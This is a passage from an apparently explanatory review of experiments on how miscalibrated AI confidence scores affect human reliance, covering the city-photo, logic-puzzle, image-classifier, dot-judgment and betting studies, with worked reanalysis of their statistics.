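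The AI was a script whose answers and scores Li's team had written in advance. It was right on 70% of the photographs for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around these averages, so the overconfident AI showed scores between 65% and 95%.

All participants judged ten practice photographs with the AI, answered a survey about it, and then judged 30 more. In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were correct or how accurate the AI was.

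Li's team call the middle AI well calibrated because its average confidence matched its accuracy. Full calibration is a stricter condition that requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. The paper does not state whether the AI's right answers had higher scores than its wrong ones. The experiments therefore show the effect of the general level of confidence, but not whether people made good use of differences in confidence between cases.

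### What the reliance rates count

The paper defines its three reliance rates as percentages of tasks, but this can't mean all 30 photographs. The AI was wrong on only nine of them, or 30%, yet the over-reliance rate reaches 41.3% in one group. Readers can work out more plausible denominators from the published averages.

What the paper calls the adoption rate fits the switch rate, whose denominator is the number of initial disagreements.

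The under-reliance rate is the share of the 21 photographs with correct AI advice on which the participant did not switch to the AI's answer. The group averages match whole numbers of decisions out of 882 (42 people times 21 photographs). Because the rate includes photographs where the participant already had the right answer, a rate of 73% does not mean that people rejected 73% of the good advice.

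The published over-reliance rate best matches the share of a participant's switches that went to a wrong answer. Estimates of that share come within four points of the published rate in all six groups across the two experiments. This reading also explains why the rate can stay level when people switch much less often, since switches to right and wrong answers can fall in the same proportion.

### Two ways to lose five points

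The table shows the first experiment's results. The last three rows are in percentage points of all 30 photographs. The figure for corrected mistakes is calculated from the under-reliance rate, and subtracting the gain in accuracy from that figure gives the right answers given up. This assumes that people changed their answers only to adopt the AI's.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
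|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Over-reliance rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Under-reliance rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Own mistakes corrected | 11.7 | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| Right answers given up | 5.2 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Both biases lowered participants' accuracy by about five points compared with the calibrated AI (p = .018 for overconfidence and p = .005 for underconfidence). People with the overconfident AI corrected about as many of their own mistakes as the calibrated group but changed more answers that had been right. People with the underconfident AI changed slightly fewer right answers than the calibrated group but left many more of their mistakes uncorrected.

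The rise in under-reliance from 73.0% to 83.3% looks modest because the rate includes many photographs where participants didn't need to change their answer. If participants were wrong at first on 35% of the 21 photographs where the AI was right, they needed its help on about seven. They would have taken that help about 77% of the time with the calibrated AI and about 48% of the time with the underconfident AI.

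Li's team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They conclude that changes in reliance fully explain the loss of accuracy. This is nearly true by arithmetic, because accuracy can change only when people change their answers, and nearly all of those changes are presumably switches to the AI's answer.

If participants began at about 65% accuracy, those with the calibrated AI finished at about 77%, above the AI's own 70%. The groups with biased scores also finished above the AI, at around 72%. People and the AI may share fewer mistakes here than in the income experiment, since a scripted AI's mistakes need not fall on the photographs that people find hard. Someone who recognizes a building can reject a wrong answer whatever its confidence score. People may have fewer chances to catch a real image classifier's mistakes this way.

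### Why few people noticed

After the practice photographs, the survey explained the terms "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" and asked which one described the AI. In the two groups with biased scores, 26% to 29% chose correctly, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Participants received no feedback, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, which were wrong about a third of the time. Feedback on ten photographs would not have helped much. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a 32% chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right, and one that is right 60% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting seven or more right. Seven correct answers out of ten would therefore be consistent with an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

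Ratings of trust in the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability were all close to 5 on a seven-point scale, with no significant differences between the groups. But on the next 30 photographs, the group with the overconfident AI switched in 70% of disagreements and the group with the underconfident AI in 40%, an effect of the scores that a survey of trust alone would not have detected.

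### A larger effect than in speed dating

This 29-point difference is a much larger effect than Rechkemmer and Yin found in their speed-dating experiment. The effect of confidence on switching had a Cohen's d of about 1.3 in the city experiment and 0.15 or less in theirs, even though their two score ranges were further apart (about 25 points) than the overconfident and underconfident averages here (about 20).

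The most obvious explanation is the one Rechkemmer and Yin offered for stronger effects in earlier studies. They always displayed the AI's stated accuracy, while participants in the first city experiment could judge the AI's accuracy only from the scores. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to vary the accuracy figure within one experiment.

### Disclosing the bias

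In the second experiment, Li's team told participants before the practice photographs whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants had to stay on the page with this information for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. They received feedback after each practice photograph and, at the end of practice, saw the AI's accuracy and their own. They again received no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

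About three quarters of the participants given biased scores now described the bias correctly. However, the survey offered the same labels and definitions they had read a few minutes earlier, so this result shows only that most of them remembered and accepted what they had read. They may not have been able to detect the bias from the AI's performance.

| | Underconfident AI, disclosed | Calibrated AI, disclosed | Overconfident AI, disclosed |
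|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Over-reliance rate | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Under-reliance rate | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Own mistakes corrected | 13.8 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Right answers given up | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Disclosure greatly changed how people used the overconfident AI. Their switch rate fell by 23 points compared with the first experiment, and their over-reliance rate fell from 41.3% to 31.6% (p = .006). They gave up half as many right answers. But their under-reliance rate rose from 73.2% to 80.4% (p = .003), and the corrections they missed offset most of the benefit. Their accuracy gain was 0.8 points larger than without disclosure, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .62).

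With 42 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 4, so a modest benefit is still possible. The comparison is also between two separately recruited samples. In the overconfident groups, 36% of participants in the second experiment had a master's degree, against 12% in the first. Comparisons within the second experiment do not have this weakness, and both biased groups still gained significantly less than the calibrated group.

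When people were told that the AI was underconfident, it would have made sense for them to switch to its advice more often. But the disclosure did little to make them follow good advice. The switch rate rose by only four points and the under-reliance rate fell by three points, and neither change was statistically significant.

The calibrated group also received feedback and an accuracy figure, yet behaved almost exactly as in the first experiment, so feedback alone probably did not make people more reluctant to switch. The more likely causes are the label or the mismatch between scores and performance that it prompted people to look for. Li's team did not test the label and the feedback separately.

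### From a warning to a corrected score

To correct a biased score, a person needs to know both the direction and the size of the bias. Suppose a participant thinks a photograph shows Chicago, with a 60% chance of being right, and the overconfident AI answers New York with a score of 78%. If the AI's scores are uniformly ten points too high, the corrected score is 68%, and the participant should switch. A participant who knows only that the AI is overconfident has to guess the correction. If they subtract more than 18 points, the score falls below 60% and they wrongly keep their own answer.

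The disclosure may have encouraged corrections of that size. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. The example of underconfidence also had a gap of 20 points, twice the actual bias in the experiment. Participants did learn how accurate the AI had been in practice, but to estimate the real gap they would also have had to keep track of the average of ten changing scores.

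Correcting a score by the average gap may still be wrong for a particular photograph. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, as in the lie-detection experiment, a participant would have done better to ignore them and assume 70% accuracy on every photograph. People can't learn from any warning about the average whether the scores are related to correctness.

Not knowing how much to correct the scores can explain why people became too cautious with the overconfident AI. It is a poorer explanation for the underconfident one, because raising its scores by any amount should have led people to switch more. Li's team found signs of a more general distrust. In both groups with biased scores, trust in the AI's predictions averaged 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the calibrated group, although all three AIs were right equally often. Participants who trusted the predictions less were also somewhat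 less likely to switch to right answers (a correlation of −0.35). They seem to have taken the faulty scores as evidence that the answers were less reliable too.

The researchers suggest that people judge an AI by social rules, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill. This would explain why opposite biases led to similar behavior, but neither experiment tested it. A simpler possible explanation is that any warning about a product lowers people's opinion of it. Including a group warned about an unrelated fault would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

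Even when the AI's score is correct, people still have to judge their own chance of being right, and the displayed score can affect that judgment. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's displayed confidence (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *As Confidence Aligns*). Someone who sees high scores may therefore become surer of their own answers, and subtracting ten points from the AI's score does not undo that.

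Li's team conclude that the fundamental solution is to give people calibrated scores. If developers rescale the scores before displaying them, users don't have to estimate the correction themselves. Where developers can't do this, long practice with feedback may teach people what a score means, but ten photographs were probably too few for that.

Li's team still recommend disclosing poor calibration, because people can't adjust for a fault they don't know about. They argue that developers should also explain how confidence differs from accuracy, so that people who distrust the scores don't come to distrust the predictions too. The proposal is reasonable, but the team tested disclosure only without such an explanation, and it produced no detectable improvement in decisions.

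### An accuracy figure without scores

Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's 70% accuracy without confidence scores. The results therefore show that miscalibrated confidence is worse than confidence that is calibrated at least on average, but not that it is worse than an accuracy figure alone.

It is hard to predict how such a group would have done. If people had responded to the figure by following the AI every time, they would have been right on 70% of the photographs. That is a gain of about five points, smaller than the gain of any group that saw scores. If they had switched as selectively as the calibrated group, they would have gained about 12 points. If a designer knows the scores are biased, the right choice depends on which of these results is closer to what would happen.

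The experiments also had no group that saw the AI's answers without any performance information. Li's team acknowledge that a designer could leave out the scores, but object that this gives up the benefits of showing uncertainty. They could have measured those benefits with a control like the one in Tejeda Lemus's *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, where some participants saw only the AI's top answer and others also saw its confidence.

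## Logic puzzles and image classification with confidence that contradicts correctness

The city experiments varied the AI's average confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI that was highly confident in some of its wrong answers and unsure of some of its right ones. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and partner organizations have run related experiments with image classifiers, using a task where people can easily spot a mistake if they have time to look.

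### Confidence that fits the answer or contradicts it

In Fregosi and colleagues' study, 184 participants each worked through 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had been right only about 26% of the time, so an AI that was right half the time could still help participants considerably.

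On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence matched its correctness, meaning it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, its confidence contradicted its correctness, meaning it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. On the other five, its confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) where confidence matched correctness and by 2 points (0 to 4) where it contradicted correctness.

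The paper also gives odds for over-reliance and under-reliance. When the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the over-reliance odds are how often participants gave up their right answer divided by how often they kept it. When the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, the under-reliance odds are how often participants rejected the AI's advice divided by how often they accepted it. Odds of 1 mean both responses were equally common, and higher odds mean more mistakes.

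| AI's confidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the answer | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Contradicted the answer | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

These odds ratios exaggerate large differences, so approximate shares are easier to understand. Participants whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice a little under a third of the time when the AI's confidence was high, and about one time in eight when it was low. Those whose first answer was wrong accepted right advice nearly two thirds of the time when confidence was high, and about one time in six when it was low.

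The over-reliance figures for contradictory and high confidence are identical because they count the same answers. Wrong advice given with high confidence is always contradictory. The under-reliance figures for contradictory and low confidence are nearly the same for the same reason. So the finding that contradictory confidence increases both kinds of mistake is the same as the finding that people follow high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may also have kept their own answers because they sensed that the AI's confidence was unreliable, but the results can be explained without this.

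### A single answer cannot be calibrated

Fregosi and colleagues call an answer "calibrated" when the AI's confidence matched the answer's correctness and "miscalibrated" when it did not. But calibration is a property of many answers, and this experiment would count even a calibrated AI's occasional confident mistakes as miscalibrated. If "high" meant 90% and "low" meant 30%, a perfectly calibrated AI that gave seven answers with high confidence and eight with low would, on average, give about three whose confidence contradicted their correctness.

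The experiment varied discrimination, not calibration. Among the eight answers where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUC for those answers alone would be 1. It would be 0 for the seven answers where confidence contradicted correctness. Fregosi and colleagues describe their subject as poor metacognitive sensitivity, which is Li and Steyvers's term for poor discrimination. The labels "high", "medium" and "low" don't correspond to any particular frequency of right answers, so their calibration can't be checked.

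The 20-point gain is therefore not an estimate of what developers would achieve by calibrating an AI, because they can't know in advance which confident answers will be wrong, and rescaling the scores would not remove those answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports an experiment that varied calibration in the strict sense, in which calibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to the model's predictions.

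Every participant saw the same mixture of good and bad confidence scores. The published averages imply that the AI gave seven answers with high confidence and eight with low, and that both groups contained the same number of right answers, probably four. The AI would then have been right on 57% of its high-confidence answers and 50% of its low-confidence ones. Over the whole session, its confidence was almost as uninformative as the random scores in the lie-detection experiment.

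Across these 15 puzzles, participants gained almost 12 points. If they started at the pilot study's 26%, they would have gained about 27 points by always accepting the AI's answer. They lost much of the possible benefit by rejecting correct answers that came with low confidence.

### Eight puzzles compared with seven others

Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and confidence, so the comparison is between one set of eight puzzles and a different set of seven. Right answers vary in how easy they are to recognize once someone points them out. If easily recognized answers were more common among the eight, accuracy would have risen more on those puzzles whatever the AI's confidence.

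The published confidence intervals show how much the results might change with other participants, but not with other puzzles, so recruiting more people would not solve this problem. The medium-confidence results suggest that the puzzles mattered. Over-reliance was 0.07 at medium confidence, lower than at either high or low confidence, whereas it should lie between the two if confidence alone determined it.

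The order of the puzzles may also have had an effect. Fregosi and colleagues put no wrong or contradictory advice in the first three puzzles, so that participants would not distrust the AI too early. Participants therefore had some time to form an opinion of the AI before they saw any contradictory advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend a random order in future studies. Randomly assigning confidence levels to puzzles for each participant would also separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the puzzle.

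The same problem affects the ratings of usefulness. On a four-point scale, participants rated advice at 2.21 on average when its confidence matched its correctness and 2.09 when its confidence contradicted it (p = .002). Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people could partly tell the two apart, but a difference of 0.12 could easily come from the puzzles. The level of confidence made a larger difference, with ratings averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

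Even so, differences between puzzles probably don't explain the whole effect on accuracy. Participants accepted right advice about four times as often when the AI's confidence was high, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar response to numerical scores. No group in the experiment saw the AI's answers without its confidence, and none knew that it was 50% accurate, so the results can't show whether people would have done better under either condition.

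### Colored borders that show where to look

Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but participants in the Air Force experiments had only 15 to 18 seconds to check a page of 15 pictures that a classifier had labeled. A green border meant that the model's confidence was 80% or higher, and a yellow border meant that it was lower. Participants corrected any mistakes they noticed and lost $0.25 of their bonus for each picture that ended up with the wrong label. The borders only had to help them decide where to look first, not whether to trust the AI's judgment over their own.

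Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, randomly assigned 130 people to one of two models. One model's confidence was high whether its answers were right or wrong, while the other's followed its accuracy more closely. Participants checked ten pages that averaged three mistakes each.

People performed better with the model whose confidence followed its accuracy. Over time, they gave it higher ratings for how well it worked and how well it served its purpose, and they became more willing to rely on it. The two groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the way their model worked.

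The researchers call the first model uncalibrated, but this label is also misleading given what participants saw. The model made three mistakes in 15 pictures, so it was right 80% of the time, which is about what a green border meant. A page of green borders therefore described the model's overall accuracy on that page fairly accurately. But like the constant score of 75% in the first section, it didn't help participants find the mistakes.

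Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, analyzed what the same 130 people wrote about the task. Two of the researchers sorted the comments into themes without knowing which model each person had used. People whose model marked likely mistakes were at least four times as likely to mention that it was accurate when confident, and at least three times as likely to express trust. They also more often mentioned using the borders. One described losing money until they decided to rely on the model and look only at pictures with yellow borders.

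People with the always-confident model were about twice as likely as the other group to mention checking every picture. Checking them all was sensible, because a border that is nearly always green can't help narrow the search. One participant said they had enough time to consider every picture but would probably have used the confidence levels if the model had made more mistakes.

These comments help explain the difference in performance, but Meyers and colleagues report only relative frequencies, without significance tests. Some of the larger ratios may come from only a few comments. Neither analysis included people who saw the labels without borders, so it is unclear whether a constant green border is worse than none.

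### Accuracy and confidence varied together

The laboratory's researchers also varied accuracy and confidence separately. In a 2024 experiment, 23 crowdworkers each used four models in random order, checking five pages with each model. The table shows what each page of 15 pictures contained. The AUC column gives the highest possible value for that number of mistakes and yellow borders.

| Model | Mistakes | Yellow borders | Unavoidable mismatch | Highest AUC |
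|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, high confidence | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Accurate, low confidence | 1 | 5 | Four right labels with yellow borders | 0.86 |
| Inaccurate, low confidence | 5 | 5 | None | 1 |
| Inaccurate, high confidence | 5 | 1 | Four wrong labels with green borders | 0.60 |

Participants did significantly worse with the inaccurate, highly confident model than with any of the other three. They also found it the hardest to work with, and some said its confident mistakes made its labels harder to review. They were slowest to correct its mistakes, although the difference in speed was significant only in comparison with the accurate, highly confident model.

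Accuracy and confidence interacted significantly in their effects on performance (p = .004) and decision time (p = .002). A model's confidence had no detectable effect on performance when the model made one mistake per page, but when it made five, people did much better if the borders marked the mistakes. Testing only accurate models would therefore have suggested that confidence hardly matters. Low accuracy would also have looked less harmful than it can be if the borders had always marked the mistakes.

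Two of the models had at least four mismatched borders per page, so the number of mismatches doesn't explain the result. A yellow border on a correct label makes the user spend a moment checking a picture that needs no correction, while a green border on a wrong label may lead the user to miss the mistake or take longer to find it. Yellow borders on correct labels had little effect here, but only because people could check the pictures themselves. In the logic puzzles, participants often couldn't check the AI's answer, and low confidence led them to reject most of the correct advice they needed. Showing low confidence in correct answers is therefore much more harmful when the user can't verify them.

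The experiment was small. A programming error on one page for the inaccurate, highly confident model also counted two wrong labels as correct, so participants who corrected them lost credit. This made performance with that model look worse than it was.

In a later experiment, reported in *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant again used models that differed in accuracy and confidence, and the effect of accuracy again depended on confidence. In most comparisons, people performed worse and took longer with the inaccurate, highly confident model, and they trusted it less. Overconfidence went with lower trust here, unlike in the first city experiment, perhaps because people could recognize the mistakes and compare several models.

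The four-model comparison can't separate the effects of calibration and discrimination. The inaccurate, highly confident model had the poorest discrimination, but it was also overconfident, since at most ten of its 14 green borders (71%) were on correct labels. Another model could be tested with five yellow borders placed without regard to its mistakes. If people did as badly with it as with the overconfident model, the main problem would be the failure to point out mistakes, not the general level of confidence.

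### When the borders mark every mistake

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) tested how people use a display that marks every mistake an image classification model makes. The 130 participants checked five pages of 15 pictures, with 18 seconds per page. Each page had five mistakes, all marked with yellow borders. Half of the participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs, which the model had learned to classify, and the other half saw mistakes on animals it had not learned, such as squirrels.

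| | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected per page (of 5) | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct a mistake | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Rated understanding of how the model works (1–5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Participants could see why a model trained on cats and dogs would fail on a squirrel, which may explain why they felt they understood it better. Harris and colleagues had expected this group to also correct more mistakes, but it corrected fewer. Participants may have worked too quickly because the borders seemed dependable, although Harris and colleagues note that the difference could also be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

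Participants in both groups noticed that the yellow borders marked the mistakes. Some corrected those pictures and left the rest to the model. Many others also checked the pictures with green borders, including one who recognized the pattern but "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Some considered the model reliable because it marked its mistakes, while others considered it unreliable because it made mistakes at all.

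Checking the green borders was reasonable at first. After one page, a participant had seen only ten of them. Even if all ten labels were right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. After five pages and 50 right labels, it could still be as high as about 6%. A few extra checks are worth making to catch a possible mistake, as long as there is time for them.

However, the checking may also have introduced errors. Participants lost an average of $1.70 in bonuses, equivalent to about seven wrong final labels. They had failed to correct only about three of the model's mistakes, which suggests that they also changed some correct labels. Harris and colleagues did not include a group without borders, which would have shown how much of the benefit people still received while checking pictures that the model had labeled correctly.

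## Dot judgments and betting games that teach what a score means

Participants in the Air Force experiments could look at a picture and see that its label was wrong. In the dot and betting experiments, the AI's confidence score was the only useful information people had, and after every answer they learned whether the AI had been right. The results show how well people can learn what a biased score means from experience, without being told about the bias as participants were in the second city experiment.

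### Fifty judgments with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people 50 one-second animations of moving colored dots. After each animation, participants saw the AI's answer about which color had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each correct judgment earned them one cent. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so watching closely did not help. The simulated AI was right half the time, but participants did not know this.

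Participants saw one of four kinds of score. The last column of the table gives the accuracy someone would get by judging the AI right when its score is above 50%, judging it wrong when the score is below 50%, and guessing when it is exactly 50%. These figures are calculated from the published score distributions.

| Scores | Typical score when AI right | Typical score when AI wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 | Accuracy with a 50% cut-off |
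|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 97% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | 75% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 3% |

The overconfident and underconfident groups finished well above 75%, so they must have moved their cut-off. This is good evidence that people can correct a constant bias when they get feedback on every case. At first, the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

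But correcting bias explains only part of the improvement. The standard group could have been right 97% of the time from the start by using the obvious cut-off, yet they began at 62% and gained 24 points. They may have spent the early trials learning that the score was useful and their own impression of the dots was not. The other groups had to learn this too.

### The learning model, step by step

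Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $c$ are $\log(c/(1-c))$, which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. The model assumes that a person converts the displayed confidence $c_t$ on trial $t$ into a perceived accuracy $v_t$, their own estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

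*Baseline trust*, $b_t$, raises or lowers the estimate regardless of the score. *Sensitivity to confidence*, $w_t$, is how much the person responds to the score. If it is 0, they ignore the score, and if it is negative, they treat high scores as a bad sign. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every score at face value.

After the feedback, the person compares their estimate with the outcome $g_t$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$, is the prediction error. Both numbers then change in proportion to it:

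$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the change. Each has one value for trials where the AI is right and another for trials where it is wrong. The update is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward.

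Suppose a person in the overconfident group starts with $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.6$, close to the averages Li and Steyvers estimated. The AI displays 70%, which has log-odds of 0.85.

1. The perceived log-odds are 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 75%.
2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.
3. The estimated learning rate for baseline trust after a wrong answer is 0.46, so $b$ falls from 0.6 to 0.25.
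4. The rate for sensitivity is only 0.05, so $w$ falls from 0.60 to 0.57.
5. The next time the AI displays 70%, the person's perceived accuracy is 68%.

After one surprise, this person's trust in a score of 70% has fallen by seven points. A wrong answer with a score of 20% would have increased their sensitivity, because the log-odds of 20% are negative and the two minus signs cancel. It makes sense that people would learn from such a trial that low scores are a warning.

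Over the 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Sensitivity rose from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 in these two groups and the standard group. These averages imply that people came to expect the AI to be right when its score was above about 66% in the overconfident group and 29% in the underconfident group. The best cut-offs were 75% and 25%, so the overconfident group had not fully corrected for the AI's overconfidence.

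The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' decisions, but participants never stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right. The model infers this from how often they judged it right. Someone who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right, and sensibly answers "correct" every time, would therefore look certain. Spain and Bliss's students instead roughly matched their answers to the score. A change in the model's estimate could therefore reflect a change in what people believe or in how they turn that belief into an answer.

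Li and Steyvers also conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors. In the overconfident group, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers, and sensitivity changed faster after right ones. Li and Steyvers suggest that people quickly lose trust after highly confident mistakes, but only about 1% of the AI's wrong answers in this group had a displayed score of 80% or more.

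### Scores that mean the opposite

The reversed scores were as informative as the standard ones, since a person who knew about the reversal could also have been right 97% of the time. Participants' average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but this average combines learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. If the non-learners were right about half the time, the remaining participants must have averaged about 84%, almost as high as the averages in the other conditions.

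The 44% is a rough figure because someone who guessed on all 20 trials would have a 13% chance of counting as a learner, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would have a 23% chance of counting as a non-learner.

Both groups began by believing that higher scores were better. By the last trial, learners averaged a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had reversed the rule. Non-learners averaged 0.01, which means they had stopped using the scores. Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial belief, but this group seems to have given it up without discovering that the opposite was true. Ignoring reversed scores wastes the information in them but is still better than believing them, as with the swapped scores in the first section's worked example.

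In the model, the difference comes from learning rates. After wrong AI answers, the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among non-learners. But Li and Steyvers defined the two groups by how well they had learned, so the rates describe the difference more than they explain it. Some people may never have considered that higher AI confidence could mean lower accuracy.

### The standard scores were not calibrated

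The name "standard" suggests a calibrated AI for comparison with the distorted ones. The published distributions show otherwise. In log-odds, the standard scores followed a bell curve centered on 1 when the AI was right and on −1 when it was wrong, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the AI was right half the time, the true log-odds of a right answer at a displayed log-odds of $x$ depend only on the relative heights of the two curves at that point:

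$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8x$$

The true log-odds are eight times the displayed ones. A displayed 60% has log-odds of 0.405, so the true log-odds are 3.24, or a 96% chance of being right. The next table gives the true chances for each kind of score, allowing for the rounding on screen.

| Displayed score | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
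|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 5% | over 99% |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | under 1% | over 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99% | 26% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% | under 1% |

The standard scores averaged 50%, the same as the AI's accuracy, so they were neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. But individual scores were much too close to 50%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 24 points. In the model, a person who took the scores at face value would have a sensitivity of 1, and a person who understood them perfectly would have a sensitivity of 8. The rise in sensitivity to nearly 3 therefore partly corrected for the scores being too close to 50%.

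No group saw calibrated scores, so the experiment can't show whether calibration would have saved people the effort of learning. It also had no group that knew only the AI's accuracy. That comparison matters less here, because knowing that an AI is right half the time doesn't help people judge its individual answers.

### An unusually clear signal

In three of the four conditions, nearly every score fell clearly on either the "right" or the "wrong" side of the best cut-off. The AUC was above 0.99, compared with roughly 0.61 for the least informative model in the speed-dating experiment. Li and Steyvers separated the scores this widely to make learning easier. If the scores had an AUC of 0.77, as in the first section's worked example, and again followed bell curves for an AI that was right half the time, even an ideal observer would be right only about 70% of the time. Feedback would often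 contradict the correct rule, so people would need many more trials to find it.

An AI that is right half the time also makes frequent mistakes that its user can learn from. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the user would see only two or three mistakes in 50 cases.

The dot task also avoided the main difficulty of the income and city experiments, where people had to weigh the AI's score against their own chance of being right. With the dots, people had no useful judgment of their own and needed only one cut-off for the score. Comparing the AI with another judge requires a better understanding of the score, because the person has to know roughly how often the AI is right when it shows 70%.

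Stanciu and Fiser's *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (2022) tested this harder skill with 60 people and two fictitious human advisers. Participants watched the advisers answer 120 questions and saw the correct answer each time. Every 30 questions, they saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets in which the advisers always disagreed and the participants had no other evidence.

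In the main comparisons, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was about 15 points overconfident or underconfident. A participant who corrected for this would sometimes side with the adviser who sounded less sure. Stanciu and Fiser predicted that people would do this, but the data did not support the prediction. More confident advisers had more influence only when they were also calibrated, so participants noticed something about the advisers' reliability but did not use it to make the right correction for each bet.

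Several differences between the two experiments could explain the weaker result. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to keep track of two advisers and got no feedback while betting, and the bias was smaller. But their task was closer to ordinary use of a decision aid, where a person has to compare a biased score with something else.

### A few confident errors in a betting game

A run of misleading scores can also do lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had 297 people work through 60 questions with a simulated question-answering AI. Participants saw each question with the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on that judgment. They then learned the result and won or lost their stake. The researchers first tried real trivia, but switched to invented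 questions with a key fact missing after some people looked up the answers. The score was therefore again the only useful cue.

On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. An answer scored above 55% was therefore always right, and one scored below 45% was always wrong, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call the scores calibrated. The ranges imply an expected calibration error of about 27 percentage points. They report 0.29% for the control group, probably meaning 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

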